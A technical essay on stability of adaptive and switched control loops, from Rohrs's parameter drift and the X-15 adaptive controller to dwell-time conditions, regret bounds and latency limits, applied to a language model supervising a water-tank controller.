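By 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive algorithms were stable for plants whose structure was known. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested such algorithms on a plant that differed slightly from the assumed structure. The designer's model was dy/dt = −y + 2u, but the simulated plant also had two fast, well-damped modes between the command u and the output y. Their time constant was about a fifteenth of a second, similar to a short actuator lag. The controller was u = k_y·y + k_r·r, where r is the reference, and the algorithm adjusted both gains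 to make the output follow a desired response.

In the designer's model, any negative k_y gives a stable loop. With the fast modes included, the loop becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17. The algorithm started at −0.65, and the ideal value in the designer's model is −1, so k_y seemed to be well within the stable range.

With a constant reference and a small sinusoidal disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output appeared to settle, but k_y drifted steadily for several hundred seconds until the loop became unstable. The drift occurs because the update law changes k_y in proportion to the error multiplied by the measured output. Both contain the disturbance, so their product includes its square, which is never negative and therefore does not average to zero. Halving the disturbance makes the drift take about four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues saw the same drift at every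 disturbance frequency they tried under a constant reference, including zero frequency (a constant offset).

Limiting the adaptation rate only delays when k_y reaches −17, and someone watching the output would have little warning.

A different failure appeared when the reference contained a strong sinusoid at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the fast modes delay the response by half a cycle. Corrections then reinforced the error, and the simulation diverged within 20 seconds. When the instability began, both gains were still well inside the range that keeps the loop stable if they are fixed. No instability appeared with a sinusoid of similar size at 8 radians per second.

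In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other control methods. The 1985 version allows the use of these algorithms where a known stable backup controller or another "safety net" can take over.

In a commentary published with Rohrs and colleagues' paper, the adaptive control researcher Karl Johan Åström disagreed with their diagnosis and blamed a lack of excitation, meaning that the signals in the loop did not vary enough to determine the parameters. A constant reference determines only one number, the steady output. In the designer's model, every pair of gains with k_r = 0.5 − k_y gives the correct steady output, so the data cannot distinguish between these pairs and a disturbance can push the gains along the whole line. Åström's advice was "don't fit a model to bad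 data." He recommended monitoring the excitation and, when it is poor, either adding a test signal or switching adaptation off.

The two accounts are compatible. Rohrs and colleagues accept that a varied reference can stop the drift, but say it has to be strong at low frequencies, because their destabilising inputs would have counted as informative by the usual measure. They add that the resulting margin may be extremely small.

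A language model that tunes the tank's controller has the same lack of information. When demand is steady and the level sits at its set point, the log contains little except sensor noise. If the model is asked every 15 minutes whether the gains need improvement, it may still propose a small change each time, and the level will show no sign of a problem until the gains are far from where they started.

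### The X-15's gain changer

One of the three X-15s, rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space, carried an adaptive flight control system. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised each gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, at the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. No one had to supply a table of gains for each speed and altitude. Over 65 flights, the system performed well in many respects, and it damped the aircraft's motion during re-entry earlier than the fixed-gain system in the other two aircraft.

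The method depended on detecting the oscillation, and several things could interfere with that. Lost motion in the mechanical linkages absorbed small movements, so gains stayed at their maximum during re-entry even as thicker air made the control surfaces more effective and required lower gains. Electrical noise had the opposite effect and pushed gains too low. Large commands from the pilot saturated the electronics, which masked the oscillation and let the gain climb past its critical value. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in pitch could leave no movement available for roll control. On two flights, this made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

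On 15 November 1967 the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5, and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. NASA says the saturation problem occurred immediately after the aircraft had recovered from a spin, so saturation does not explain why it entered the spin. The resulting loss of damping and effective control let the remaining motions persist until the forces exceeded the strength of the structure and the aircraft broke up.

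The trouble had begun earlier in the flight. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* describes how, during the climb, an onboard experiment caused an electrical disturbance that affected the small control rockets and the inertial computer. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) finds that failures in electrical power, flight control and instrumentation all affected the pilot's decisions, and that oversights in the cockpit interface design also contributed. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour on that flight in a simulation with a detailed model of the original adaptive controller. This supports the view that the controller played a role, but does not show that it was the only cause.

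The problem NASA describes was that the gain was already too high for the flight condition, so a slower gain changer would not have solved it. Lowering the upper limit on the gain as the air grew denser would have addressed the problem directly, but it would have required the air data that the adaptive design was meant to do without.

### Projection, dead zones and leakage

A timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) shows a series of modifications to adaptive laws after Rohrs's example, followed much later by guaranteed robustness margins. Projection, dead zones and leakage are three of the standard modifications.

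Projection keeps the parameters inside a chosen set. The update law runs unchanged within the set, and at the edge software removes the part of any update that points outwards. If the set is convex and contains the ideal parameters, removing that part never takes the estimate further from them, so the original stability proof still holds. In Rohrs's example, confining k_y between −5 and 0 would keep it well away from −17. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states can all be measured. But projection helps only if the set is chosen well. A designer who trusted the first-order model might have set the limit at −30, which would have let k_y reach −17.

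A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is smaller than disturbances alone could produce. It would halt the drift in the quiet loop if the designer knows how large the disturbances can be. However, the controller no longer corrects errors below the threshold.

Leakage pulls each parameter towards a default value θ₀:

dθ/dt = (normal update) − σ(θ − θ₀).

If a disturbance pushes a gain at a steady 0.03 per second and σ is 0.01 per second, the gain settles 3 units from its default instead of drifting forever. The pull toward the default also keeps the gain away from its best value when there is no disturbance.

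These remedies are still used for neural networks that learn during operation. In *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, Patil (2026) combines projection with leakage in a network that learns a system's dynamics from streaming data, and proves that the error in the network's parameters stays bounded. The leakage adds a term to that bound. Patil also notes that without excitation, no update law can locate the parameters more precisely than the projection set does.

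Classical adaptive control proofs add the parameter error to the Lyapunov function and choose the update law so that the terms of unknown sign cancel. A language model that returns settings from a prompt has no written update law to choose, so the terms can't be made to cancel this way, and there is no proof that its settings approach good ones. The loop is still stable as long as it is stable at every permitted setting when that setting is held fixed, and the settings change slowly enough.

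Projection carries over best, because software can clip a proposed gain without any knowledge of how the model chose it.

A dead zone here is a rule for when to accept a proposal. For the tank, software could reject any new gain unless, since the last retuning, the level has moved more than sensor noise and ordinary changes in demand would explain. If the level has been steady for too long, the supervisor could shift the set point by a few centimetres, within its permitted range, then retune from the response. This follows Åström's advice and prevents the model from tuning on noise.

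Leakage carries over less well to a language model. Software can move k back towards 0.5 between calls, and with σ = 0.01 per minute this would use at most a tenth of the tank's rate limit. For the inventory, a slow return to a known value would replace the fallback of keeping the last one. But how far the gain can stray still depends on how strongly the updates oppose the leak. A classical law has a formula for its updates, whereas a language model may request the same gain again after the leak has lowered it.

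## Setting limits on how often the agent switches strategy

A rate limit works for a gain because the gain can move to its new value through intermediate ones. When an agent replaces one controller with another, there are usually no intermediate values. Software can blend the outputs of two controllers, which needs its own stability conditions, but most supervisors simply switch, so the analyst has to limit how often they switch. The tank's inventory allows the supervisor to change between the mild and the strong integral gain every five minutes, which is slightly too often.

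### A separate Lyapunov function for each controller

With the gains k and k_I fixed, the tank has the Lyapunov function V = x² + k·x·z + k_I·z², which shrinks at rate k. V depends on k_I, so the mild and strong gains have different functions, V₁ and V₂ respectively.

When the agent switches from mild to strong, the level error x and the accumulated error z do not change. But the quantity guaranteed to shrink changes from V₁ to V₂, which can be up to 9.1 times as large at the same state. The tank diverged earlier because these jumps came too close together for the decay between them to offset them.

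The tank without integral action needed no limit on switching, because x² decreases under every gain. With integral action at k = 0.2, the loop is not stable under every switching pattern, so no single function decreases under both integral gains.

### The average dwell-time condition

Suppose every controller p has a Lyapunov function V_p that shrinks at rate γ or faster while that controller is in force. Suppose also that no function is ever more than ν times another at the same state. Write V for the function of whichever controller is active. V falls by a factor e^(−γt) over a time t without switches and grows by at most ν at each switch, so after a time T with N switches

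V(T) ≤ ν^N · e^(−γT) · V(0).

Now limit the number of switches in every interval of length T to

N ≤ N₀ + T/τ_a.

Here τ_a is the average dwell time, and the chatter bound N₀ allows a few switches in quick succession. Substituting gives

V(T) ≤ ν^(N₀) · e^(−(γ − ln ν/τ_a)T) · V(0).

V therefore decays exponentially if

τ_a > ln ν / γ.

Hespanha and Morse introduced this approach in their 1999 paper, *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. They proved that for any closed and bounded set of stable linear loops, some finite average dwell time guarantees exponential stability, regardless of the chatter bound. Later work also commonly cites Daniel Liberzon's 2003 textbook, *Switching in Systems and Control*.

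For the tank at k = 0.2, γ is 0.2 per minute. With the original V₁ and V₂, ν is 9.1, so the average interval between switches must exceed 11 minutes. V can grow only on the switch from mild to strong, but the condition applies the factor of 9.1 to both switches. Multiplying a Lyapunov function by a constant does not change its decay rate, so V₂ can be divided by 3. Each switch then multiplies V by at most 3.0, and the required average falls to 5.5 minutes.

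The five-minute minimum in the inventory is below that figure. The loop can diverge with this minimum, although being below the figure would not alone prove instability. If the supervisor repeatedly holds the mild gain for 5 minutes and the strong gain for 5.7, oscillations grow by about half a per cent per cycle and double roughly once a day. A six-minute minimum prevents this. V then shrinks to 0.30 of its value between switches, and the next switch multiplies it by at most 3.0, which leaves it about 9% smaller. This calculation assumes fixed k and current measurements. Retuning k or adding latency would use up some of γ and lengthen the required interval.

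### A fixed minimum and an average are different limits

With N₀ = 1, the limit is a fixed minimum time between switches. With N₀ = 2, the agent can make two switches close together, for example to undo a mistake, but must then wait. A larger N₀ also loosens the bound on V, which is proportional to ν^(N₀). On the tank, raising N₀ from 1 to 2 multiplies the bound on V by 3.0 and the bound on the size of the oscillation by about 1.7.

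An interval that is safe as a fixed minimum can be unsafe as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, show this with two lightly damped oscillators:

- Mode 1: dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = −2x₁ − 0.1x₂
- Mode 2: dx₁/dt = −0.03x₁ + x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ − 0.03x₂

The system is provably stable if every mode stays in force for at least 2.1 units of time. But repeatedly alternating 1.11 units of mode 1 with 4.71 units of mode 2 makes the state grow by about 10% per cycle, even though the average interval is 2.9 units. Mode 1 lasts just long enough for a quarter turn, which stretches the state by a factor of √2. Mode 2 then turns the state back to the axis where mode 1 will stretch it again, but damps it too weakly to undo the first stretch in that time.

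An engineer who finds a safe interval by simulating regular switching should therefore enforce it as a minimum with no exceptions. The condition τ_a > ln ν/γ covers both kinds of limit, but it tends to give a longer interval than a fixed minimum requires. Della Rossa and Tanwani also prove a converse. If the state stays within a bound that grows by a fixed factor at each switch and decays exponentially between switches, Lyapunov functions exist that certify the bound. When a calculation fails for such a loop, the analyst may only have chosen the wrong functions.

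A minimum dwell time may not ensure stability if the modes do not decay exponentially. *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions* (Tanwani, 2022) gives a nonlinear example in which each mode is stable but no dwell time, however long, makes the switched system stable. The modes follow the same paths as two linear modes that diverge under bad switching, but the state moves more and more slowly as it nears the target. Close enough to the target, it covers only a short stretch of path even during a long dwell time, so the bad switching pattern is still possible.

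### Enforcing the limit with a timer

The simplest way to enforce a minimum dwell time is for software to record the time of the last switch and refuse another until the dwell time has passed. The software has to restart the timer after every change of controller, including those made by an operator or a fallback rule. It should also discard refused requests and ask the agent again when switching is next allowed, because a request saved for six minutes is based on data at least six minutes old.

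The software can limit the average switching rate by issuing permits. The agent starts with N₀ permits, must use one for each switch and receives a new one every τ_a minutes, up to a maximum of N₀. It can therefore switch at most N₀ + T/τ_a times in any interval of T minutes.

A timer uses no information about the plant, so it works for any agent, but it also keeps a bad choice in place until it expires. Hespanha and Morse warn that with a nonlinear plant, a fixed dwell time can let the state escape to infinity before the supervisor is allowed to switch. In Sontag's nonlinear example, a constant input drove the state to infinity in 2.4 units of time, so a three-unit timer would expire too late. This danger arises when the list includes a controller that does not stabilise the real plant, so a timer is best suited to a list of controllers that engineers have already checked.

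### Enforcing it with a hysteresis band

Hysteresis means the threshold for switching one way differs from the threshold for switching back, as in a thermostat that turns on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Eslami and Yu use it to obtain a minimum dwell time from the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent computes a score s(t) that is positive when it prefers controller 1 and negative when it prefers controller 2. Software selects controller 1 when s rises to h, selects controller 2 when s falls to −h, and keeps the current controller in between.

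If s never changes faster than M per unit of time, consecutive switches are at least 2h/M apart. The proof is short. Just after a switch to controller 1, the score is at least h. The next switch cannot happen until the score is −h or lower, so it has to move by at least 2h, which takes at least 2h/M. The same argument works in the other direction. The loop is stable if

2h/M > ln ν / γ.

Suppose the tank's supervisor prefers the strong gain when the factory's water draw exceeds a threshold, and the measured draw changes by at most 0.05 cubic metres per minute each minute. To keep switches at least six minutes apart, h must be at least 0.15 cubic metres per minute.

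To obtain the bound M, Eslami and Yu assume that the score function is continuously differentiable, not just continuous, and that all its inputs change smoothly, including the agent's memory, the outputs of its tools and any messages from people. If a new demand forecast makes an input jump, the score jumps too, even if the function is smooth. Raw sensor noise causes a similar problem, so the score has to use filtered measurements. They also take M as a maximum over a bounded set that the state never leaves. This assumes part of what a stability proof is meant to show, so it needs a separate proof.

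An agent that answers in free text meets none of these conditions. An answer such as "Use the strong gain" contains no score. Asking the model for a number from −1 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the number can jump from one extreme to the other between calls, or even between two answers to the same prompt. No finite M then exists, and a band narrower than the full scale guarantees no minimum interval between switches. Software can supply the missing bound by passing the number through a rate limiter. With h = 0.5 and a limit of 1/6 per minute, the limited score needs six minutes to cross the band. The limiter then enforces the minimum interval, much as a timer would, but it also filters out brief changes in the model's answer.

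Eslami and Yu's simulation supports the dwell-time condition less than it seems to, because the close match between the predicted and simulated limits is a coincidence. With γ = 0.609 per second and ν = 2.2, the condition gives a minimum dwell time of 1.30 seconds. Eslami and Yu report a stability boundary near 1.2 seconds in the text and near 1.35 in a figure caption, and consider this consistent with the condition. But they calculated γ from one of the two modes and left out the delayed term in the simulated equation. With that term included and the delay set to zero, the same mode decays at only about 0.10 per second. No quadratic Lyapunov function for it can shrink faster than 0.20 per second, so with ν = 2.2 the condition would require at least 3.9 seconds.

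Hespanha and Morse's hysteresis compares the candidates by ratio. In their design, a set of estimators predicts the plant's output under different models, and each model keeps a running total of its squared prediction errors in which old errors gradually fade. The supervisor switches only when the current model's total exceeds the best one by a factor of 1 + h. With m candidates and old errors fading at rate 2λ, the average dwell time is

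τ_a = ln(1 + h) / (2λm).

With two candidates and h = 0.5, an average of six minutes between switches requires λ to be at most 0.017 per minute, so errors fade over about half an hour. The result holds with bounded noise and disturbances, under which switching may never stop. Earlier analyses of hysteresis mostly relied on showing that switching eventually stops.

A third rule allows a switch only when the new controller's Lyapunov function is no larger than the current one's. V then never jumps upwards, so the agent needs no dwell time. For the tank, with V₂ divided by 3, the agent may switch to the strong gain when the current error is large compared with the accumulated error, and to the mild gain when it is small. This is the reverse of the pattern that made the tank diverge. The rule works for free-text choices because software can calculate both functions from the state.

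*Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic* (Tan, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) gives machine-checked proofs for guards of this kind and for timers. The paper's tool, KeYmaera X, completed the proofs for eight of ten examples from the literature, nearly all with two states and two modes. The number of conditions grows with the square of the number of controllers, so checking them by hand is unreliable when there are many controllers. The proofs do not rule out that a guard allows infinitely many switches in a finite time, so adding a short timer is sensible.

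### Learning which controller costs least

These limits keep the loop stable, but they do not help the agent choose well. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) combines a dwell-time limit with a guarantee on regret, which is the switching agent's expected total cost minus the total cost of the best single controller chosen in hindsight.

In this setting, the plant moves in discrete steps, its equations are known, and the supervisor picks from N controllers. Disturbances are unknown but bounded. The cost function can change at every step, and the supervisor learns it only after acting, as when a plant's energy cost depends on an electricity price announced afterwards. The supervisor can then calculate what any other state and action would have cost at that step, which is known as full information.

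Their algorithm has four parts.

**Counterfactual costs.** After each step, the software works out how the disturbance affected the plant and replays that effect in N simulations, one for each controller. If the model predicted a level of 2.00 metres and the sensor reads 1.97, the disturbance lowered the level by 3 cm, so the software lowers the level in every simulated tank by 3 cm too. Each simulation runs as if its controller had been in use from the start. The software can therefore calculate what every controller would have cost, including those it has never used.

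**Hedge**, a standard learning algorithm, chooses each controller with probability proportional to e^(−η × total loss so far), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.5 and total losses of 10 and 12, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. The controller with the higher loss can still be chosen, in case its performance improves.

Drawing afresh from these probabilities at every step would change the controller about 39% of the time, even if the probabilities stayed the same. Lazy sampling instead keeps the current controller unless its probability has fallen. If it falls from 73% to 70%, the algorithm keeps the controller with probability 70/73, or 96%, and otherwise draws from the controllers whose probabilities have risen. At each step, every controller still has exactly the probability that Hedge assigns to it, but the overall chance of a switch in this example is 3%, the lowest these probabilities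 allow. Over T steps, the expected number of switches grows at most in proportion to ηT.

Lazy sampling makes switches rare on average, but two can still come close together. A dwell-time filter prevents this by treating the sampler's output as a proposal. After each actual switch, the filter keeps the same controller for at least τ steps, then adopts whichever one the sampler currently proposes.

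### A state bound for any sequence of proposals

The filter's guarantee starts from a property that every candidate must have by itself:

|x_t| ≤ κρ^t·|x₀| + βW.

This is input-to-state stability with exponential decay. W bounds the disturbance, and κ allows for early growth. Here ρ is the factor by which the effect of the starting state shrinks at each step, not an adaptation rate.

If a controller stays in force for at least τ steps, the state at the next switch is at most κρ^τ times its size at the last one, plus βW. When κρ^τ is below 1, these contributions form a geometric series with a finite sum. The filter therefore needs

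τ > ln κ / ln(1/ρ),

which is the discrete-time counterpart of ln ν/γ. Under this condition the state satisfies, at every step,

|x_t| ≤ κ|x₀| + (κ/(1 − κρ^τ) + 1)·βW.

If κ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the dwell time must exceed 6.6 steps, so the minimum is 7 whole steps.

| Dwell time τ | κρ^τ | Factor on βW |
|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0.957 | 47 |
| 10 steps | 0.697 | 7.6 |
| 14 steps | 0.458 | 4.7 |
| 28 steps | 0.105 | 3.2 |

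With no switching, the factor is 1. With a dwell time of 7 steps, the loop is provably bounded, but the bound is so large that a real tank might overflow without exceeding it. Doubling the dwell time cuts the factor to a tenth of its value, and doubling it again lowers the factor only slightly more. The theoretical minimum is therefore a starting point for choosing the dwell time.

The proof never uses the fact that the proposals come from Hedge. Nakamura and colleagues state the bound for any sequence of proposals, so it would also hold if a language model named the controllers, however erratic or badly timed its choices. It does not require known costs or the replay of disturbances either. But it does rest on the following assumptions:

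- Every controller on the list satisfies the inequality above with the same known κ, ρ and β. The agent may not add a controller that nobody has checked.
- The disturbance never exceeds W.
- The inequality holds from every starting state. A valve that can only open so far breaks this when the level is far from its set point, so in practice engineers have to verify it over a region that contains the final bound. A dwell time of 7 steps would require a much larger region than one of 14.
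- The active controller acts on the full, current state at each step. A late proposal from the model does no harm, but a late sensor reading is outside the proof.
- The filter runs in software that the agent cannot bypass, and the state x includes any memory in the controllers, such as the tank's accumulated error.

κ also depends on units. If an engineer measures the tank's state by x² + z², κ is about 3 and the required dwell time is 11 minutes. Weighting the accumulated error more heavily, with x² + 3z², lowers κ to about 1.75 and the dwell time to under six minutes, which is close to the figure from the rescaled Lyapunov functions.

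### Regret of order √(T log N)

For the guarantee about cost, Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the disturbances and cost functions are fixed in advance and don't respond to the supervisor's choices. This assumption would fail if the factory drew less water whenever the level fell. They further assume that costs change gradually with the state and action, and that under each controller any two trajectories with the same disturbances converge exponentially to each other.

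Their proof splits the regret into three parts:

- The cost of learning. Hedge's average cost exceeds that of the best controller by at most (ln N)/η + ηTΔ²/8, where Δ bounds the difference in cost between any two controllers at one step.
- The cost of switching. After a switch the real plant differs from the simulated one, which has been under the new controller all along. Because the trajectories converge, each switch adds at most a constant α.
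- The cost of waiting. When the filter delays a change, the supervisor runs a different controller from the one proposed. This can add up to Δ per step for at most τ steps per proposed switch.

The number of proposed switches is at most proportional to ηT. Every term in the regret bound except (ln N)/η therefore grows in proportion to ηT, and choosing η proportional to √((log N)/T) balances the two. The regret is then at most of order √(T log N), which is the best possible order even when switching carries no penalty. For a fixed list of controllers, a run 100 times as long has a regret bound only 10 times as large, so the bound on average regret per step falls to a tenth. The bound grows slowly with the number of controllers, rising by about 41% when the number goes from 4 to 16.

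A longer dwell time increases the loss from waiting, but it also tightens the bound on the state, which lowers α because α contains that bound. A dwell time just above the minimum can therefore worsen both the state bound and the regret bound.

Low regret means only that an algorithm does almost as well as the best single controller. If the tank runs best with the strong gain by day and the mild one by night, an algorithm can have almost no regret and still have a much higher control cost than a supervisor that follows the shift schedule. A language model that reads the schedule might do better than the algorithm. With the same filter, the same state bound would hold, but there would be no guarantee on control cost.

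### The numerical examples

Nakamura and colleagues tested the algorithm on a linear plant with two states, four controllers and random disturbances of up to 0.2. Each controller is stable by itself, but alternating between the first two at every step makes the state grow by about 18% every two steps. The constants κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78 require more than 6.6 steps between switches, and the filter used 7.

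In the first experiment, the cost function changed at random between two forms. Over 500 trials, the algorithm had much lower average regret than BAPS, an earlier method that receives only the cost it incurs. BAPS was tuned by searching over 80 parameter settings, but it receives far less information, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of the extra information. With these costs, two reduced versions, one without lazy sampling and one without the filter, performed about as well as the full algorithm.

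The second experiment shows why the filter is needed. It used a sequence of costs that made the first two controllers perform almost equally well, with each in turn slightly better, which encouraged the algorithm to alternate between them. Over 300 trials of up to 500 steps, the states and the regret stayed small with the filter and were much larger without it.

The theoretical bound is very loose in this example. The formula gives a maximum state of about 290 for disturbances that never exceed 0.2. The bound rules out divergence, but estimating how far the plant will actually stray requires simulation or a sharper analysis.

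### When some controllers may be destabilising

Nakamura and colleagues can require stable candidates because they know the plant. Li, Preiss and colleagues (2023) assume much less in *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees*. The plant's equations are unknown, the supervisor sees only the cost it incurs, and some candidates may destabilise the plant. At least one candidate must be good, with known κ, ρ and β, but nobody knows which.

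Their algorithm, Exp3-ISS, works in batches. For each batch, it picks a controller at random, favouring those with low estimated costs, and runs it for a fixed number of steps. At every step it checks whether the state is within the bound that a good controller would satisfy from the batch's starting state. If the state exceeds the bound, the algorithm permanently removes that controller and starts a new batch. Otherwise it updates its estimate of the controller's cost when the batch ends. If it removes every candidate, the assumed constants were too strict, and Li and colleagues suggest loosening them and starting again.

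The algorithm needs the check because an ordinary learning method can fail badly here. In a one-state example, such a method without batches failed to stabilise the plant even though most of the candidate controllers would have done so. With batches, the state still grew exponentially when most candidates were bad, and once it was large, even a good controller incurred a high cost and looked bad. When only a few candidates were bad, the method still produced large spikes because it kept retrying them.

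Exp3-ISS has regret of order N^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that grows exponentially with the number of bad controllers. Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. The exponential term arises because the algorithm may try several bad controllers in a row, each starting from the larger state left by the one before. In the stability bound, each bad controller multiplies the effect of the starting state by L_f(1 + L_π)κ, where L_f and L_π measure how sharply the plant and the controllers respond to changes. With κ = 2 and both sensitivities equal to 1, the factor is 4, so five bad controllers multiply the effect by 4⁵, or 1,024. The exponential term does not grow with T, so it matters less as a simulation gets longer, but on a physical plant the first few minutes could be enough to cause damage.

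Batching also explains part of the slower rate. A supervisor that draws afresh for each batch of b steps may switch about T/b times, whether or not the evidence has changed. Longer batches reduce switching but slow down learning, and the best compromise gives a rate of T^(2/3). Nakamura and colleagues show that their method would have the same exponent if it drew independently for each batch. Lazy sampling avoids this slower rate when the supervisor has full information. When the supervisor sees only its own costs, T^(2/3) is the best possible rate for the standard learning problem with switching costs. Li and colleagues think the same is probably true of the control problem but have not proved it.

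In simulations of a small quadrotor with 81 candidate controllers, Exp3-ISS avoided the spikes that appeared with the plain batch method. A third method, which keeps the first controller that passes a stability test, did better at first, but its regret kept growing steadily because it never searched for one that performed better.

The required dwell time is also much longer. With κ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, each batch must last at least 17 steps under Li and colleagues' condition, compared with 7 for the filter. The regret bound requires longer batches for longer runs, about 63 steps for four controllers over a million steps.

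Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, call Li and colleagues' dwell-time policy conservative and say that it limits performance. In their setting, an outside party chooses the next mode, and the algorithm decides when to switch and which gains to use. The plant is linear in each mode but its parameters are unknown, so the algorithm estimates the dwell times from data as it runs. They prove that its regret grows more slowly than the number of switches, apart from a term that counts switches likely to make later ones hurt performance more. This arrangement would suit a system in which a language model chooses the next controller and software decides when to switch.

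## Allowing for slow, failed and wrong answers from the model and its tools

The limits on retuning and switching assume that measurements are current and that each new setting is the intended one, but a language model's answer can arrive late, fail to arrive or be wrong. If the actuator waits for the model, any delay in its answer directly reduces the loop's stability margin. If the model only supplies settings to an inner loop that keeps measuring and correcting, the inner loop keeps its margin but may be using settings chosen for earlier conditions.

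### When the actuator waits for the model

The tank's delay limit applies to any similar process whose commands rest on measurements τ old: kτ must stay below π/2, or about 1.57. The limit comes from the equation

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ).

At the edge of stability, the error oscillates like cos ωt, without growing or shrinking. Substituting this into the equation gives ω = k and ωτ = π/2, so kτ = π/2. The correction then arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so it is strongest just as the error passes through zero, and it pushes the error out the other side.

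Tool-calling agents can be slow enough for this limit to matter. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) timed an agent built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as it chose tools for single requests. Adding a second model to review each tool call before execution raised the mean latency from 1.27 to 7.87 seconds. They did not test a control loop, but the limit above can be used to calculate, from each latency, the largest gain that would be stable if the agent's answers drove an actuator.

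| | Latency without reviewer | Latency with reviewer | Largest k without reviewer | Largest k with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.79 s | 4.44 s | 1.99 per second | 0.35 per second |
| Mean | 1.27 s | 7.87 s | 1.24 per second | 0.20 per second |
| 95th percentile | 3.53 s | 22.1 s | 0.44 per second | 0.07 per second |

A reviewer of this kind adds delay, but it raised accuracy from 90.9% to 91.4% on requests that needed a tool and from 84.9% to 89.6% on requests that no tool could serve.

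Even these gains are too high for most real agents, because the formula assumes a continuous stream of readings, each exactly τ old. An agent that starts a new call when the last one ends leaves each command in force until the next answer. The command rests on data τ old when it takes effect and 2τ old when the next one replaces it. From one answer to the next, the error obeys

x_(n+1) = x_n − kτ·x_(n−1),

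which settles only if kτ is below 1. For the mean latencies, the largest k is then 0.79 per second without the reviewer and 0.13 with it.

Variation in the delay lowers the limit too. If the delay can vary in any pattern between zero and τ_max, the worst pattern keeps the loop oscillating forever at kτ_max = 1.5, slightly below the limit for a constant delay. A single slow answer can also cause a large overshoot. With k = 0.2 per second, a command that stays in force for 22.1 seconds moves the state by 4.4 times the error it was meant to correct. The delay can vary much less on local hardware. *DelayOPSD*, a 2026 paper on robot control, reports a median delay of 192 milliseconds and a maximum of 255 for a model running on one GPU.

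The tank is slow, so under proportional control at k = 1 per minute it would tolerate a constant delay of up to 94 seconds. But with the strong integral gain, the limit is between 1.3 and 6.4 seconds across the permitted range of k. A reviewed agent in the valve's path would make the tank unstable at all of those settings.

### When only the settings wait for the model

Just before a supervisor changes its settings, the data behind the current ones are as old as the latency plus the interval between calls. For the tank's proportional gain, the latency is up to 11 minutes and the interval is at least 15, so the data can be 26 minutes old. If the factory's draw rises by 0.05 cubic metres per minute each minute, it rises by 1.3 cubic metres per minute in that time. A gain chosen for the old draw still gives a stable loop if it is in the verified range, but the loop may perform poorly.

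A supervisor that corrects the error it measures also forms a slow feedback loop of its own, with its own delay limit. Suppose an extra draw leaves the level 4 cm low under proportional control. At each call the supervisor moves the set point by a fraction g of the error in its data, in the opposite direction, and then waits for the level to settle. If its data are m calls old, the error obeys

x_(n+1) = x_n − g·x_(n−m).

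| Age of the data | Largest g that settles |
|---|---|
| Current | 2 |
| One call old | 1 |
| Two calls old | 0.62 |
| Five calls old | 0.28 |

A supervisor that corrects the whole error (g = 1) removes it in one step if its data are current. If the data are one call old, the supervisor makes the level swing up and down indefinitely, because it keeps correcting errors that earlier moves have already removed. The inner loop stays stable and follows each bad set point. Smaller moves stop the swings, as does subtracting the effect of earlier moves that the data don't yet show.

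The two paths can also share a processor. In *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a chip that ran both a language model and a robot's periodic motor controller. When the model's long computations could not be interrupted, the motor controller missed 74% of its deadlines. Faster memory alone reduced this only to 72%. The controller missed no deadlines when it could interrupt the model at short intervals and the chip also had the faster memory and a quicker way of making decisions. If a supervisor runs on the same computer as the inner loop, an engineer therefore has to measure the inner loop's timing while the model is running.

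### Old images and old commands

Many robots now run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into a short sequence of motor commands. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of delay in simulated driving. In one test, they gave a driving model called SimLingo a 500-millisecond deadline, which was too short for it, and held the last command whenever a plan was late. The car collided on 80 to 90% of routes. In the other test, they froze the camera image for up to three seconds at a time while the model kept replanning from the car's current speed and position, and collisions stayed near their usual rate.

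The next test used a full-size vehicle, in which a conventional controller tracked each plan using current measurements. With plans from a model called LTF, which were normally 0.8 seconds old, the vehicle completed a 143-metre route on all five trips. It also completed all six trips with an extra delay of half a second or one second. With two extra seconds, the safety driver had to take over on both trips. The vehicle drove at no more than 4 metres per second, and faster traffic would leave less time for delays.

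The vehicle tests also showed that latency can be longer than inference time. A second model, DriveVA, took 1.03 seconds to compute a plan, but 1.50 seconds passed between the camera reading and the finished plan. It missed the 1.2-second deadline every time and completed none of its five trips. Huang and colleagues consider this the clear case of a model that was too slow. However, DriveVA's plans came from images about 2.3 seconds old, and LTF completed the route with plans from images just as old, so latency may not be the only cause.

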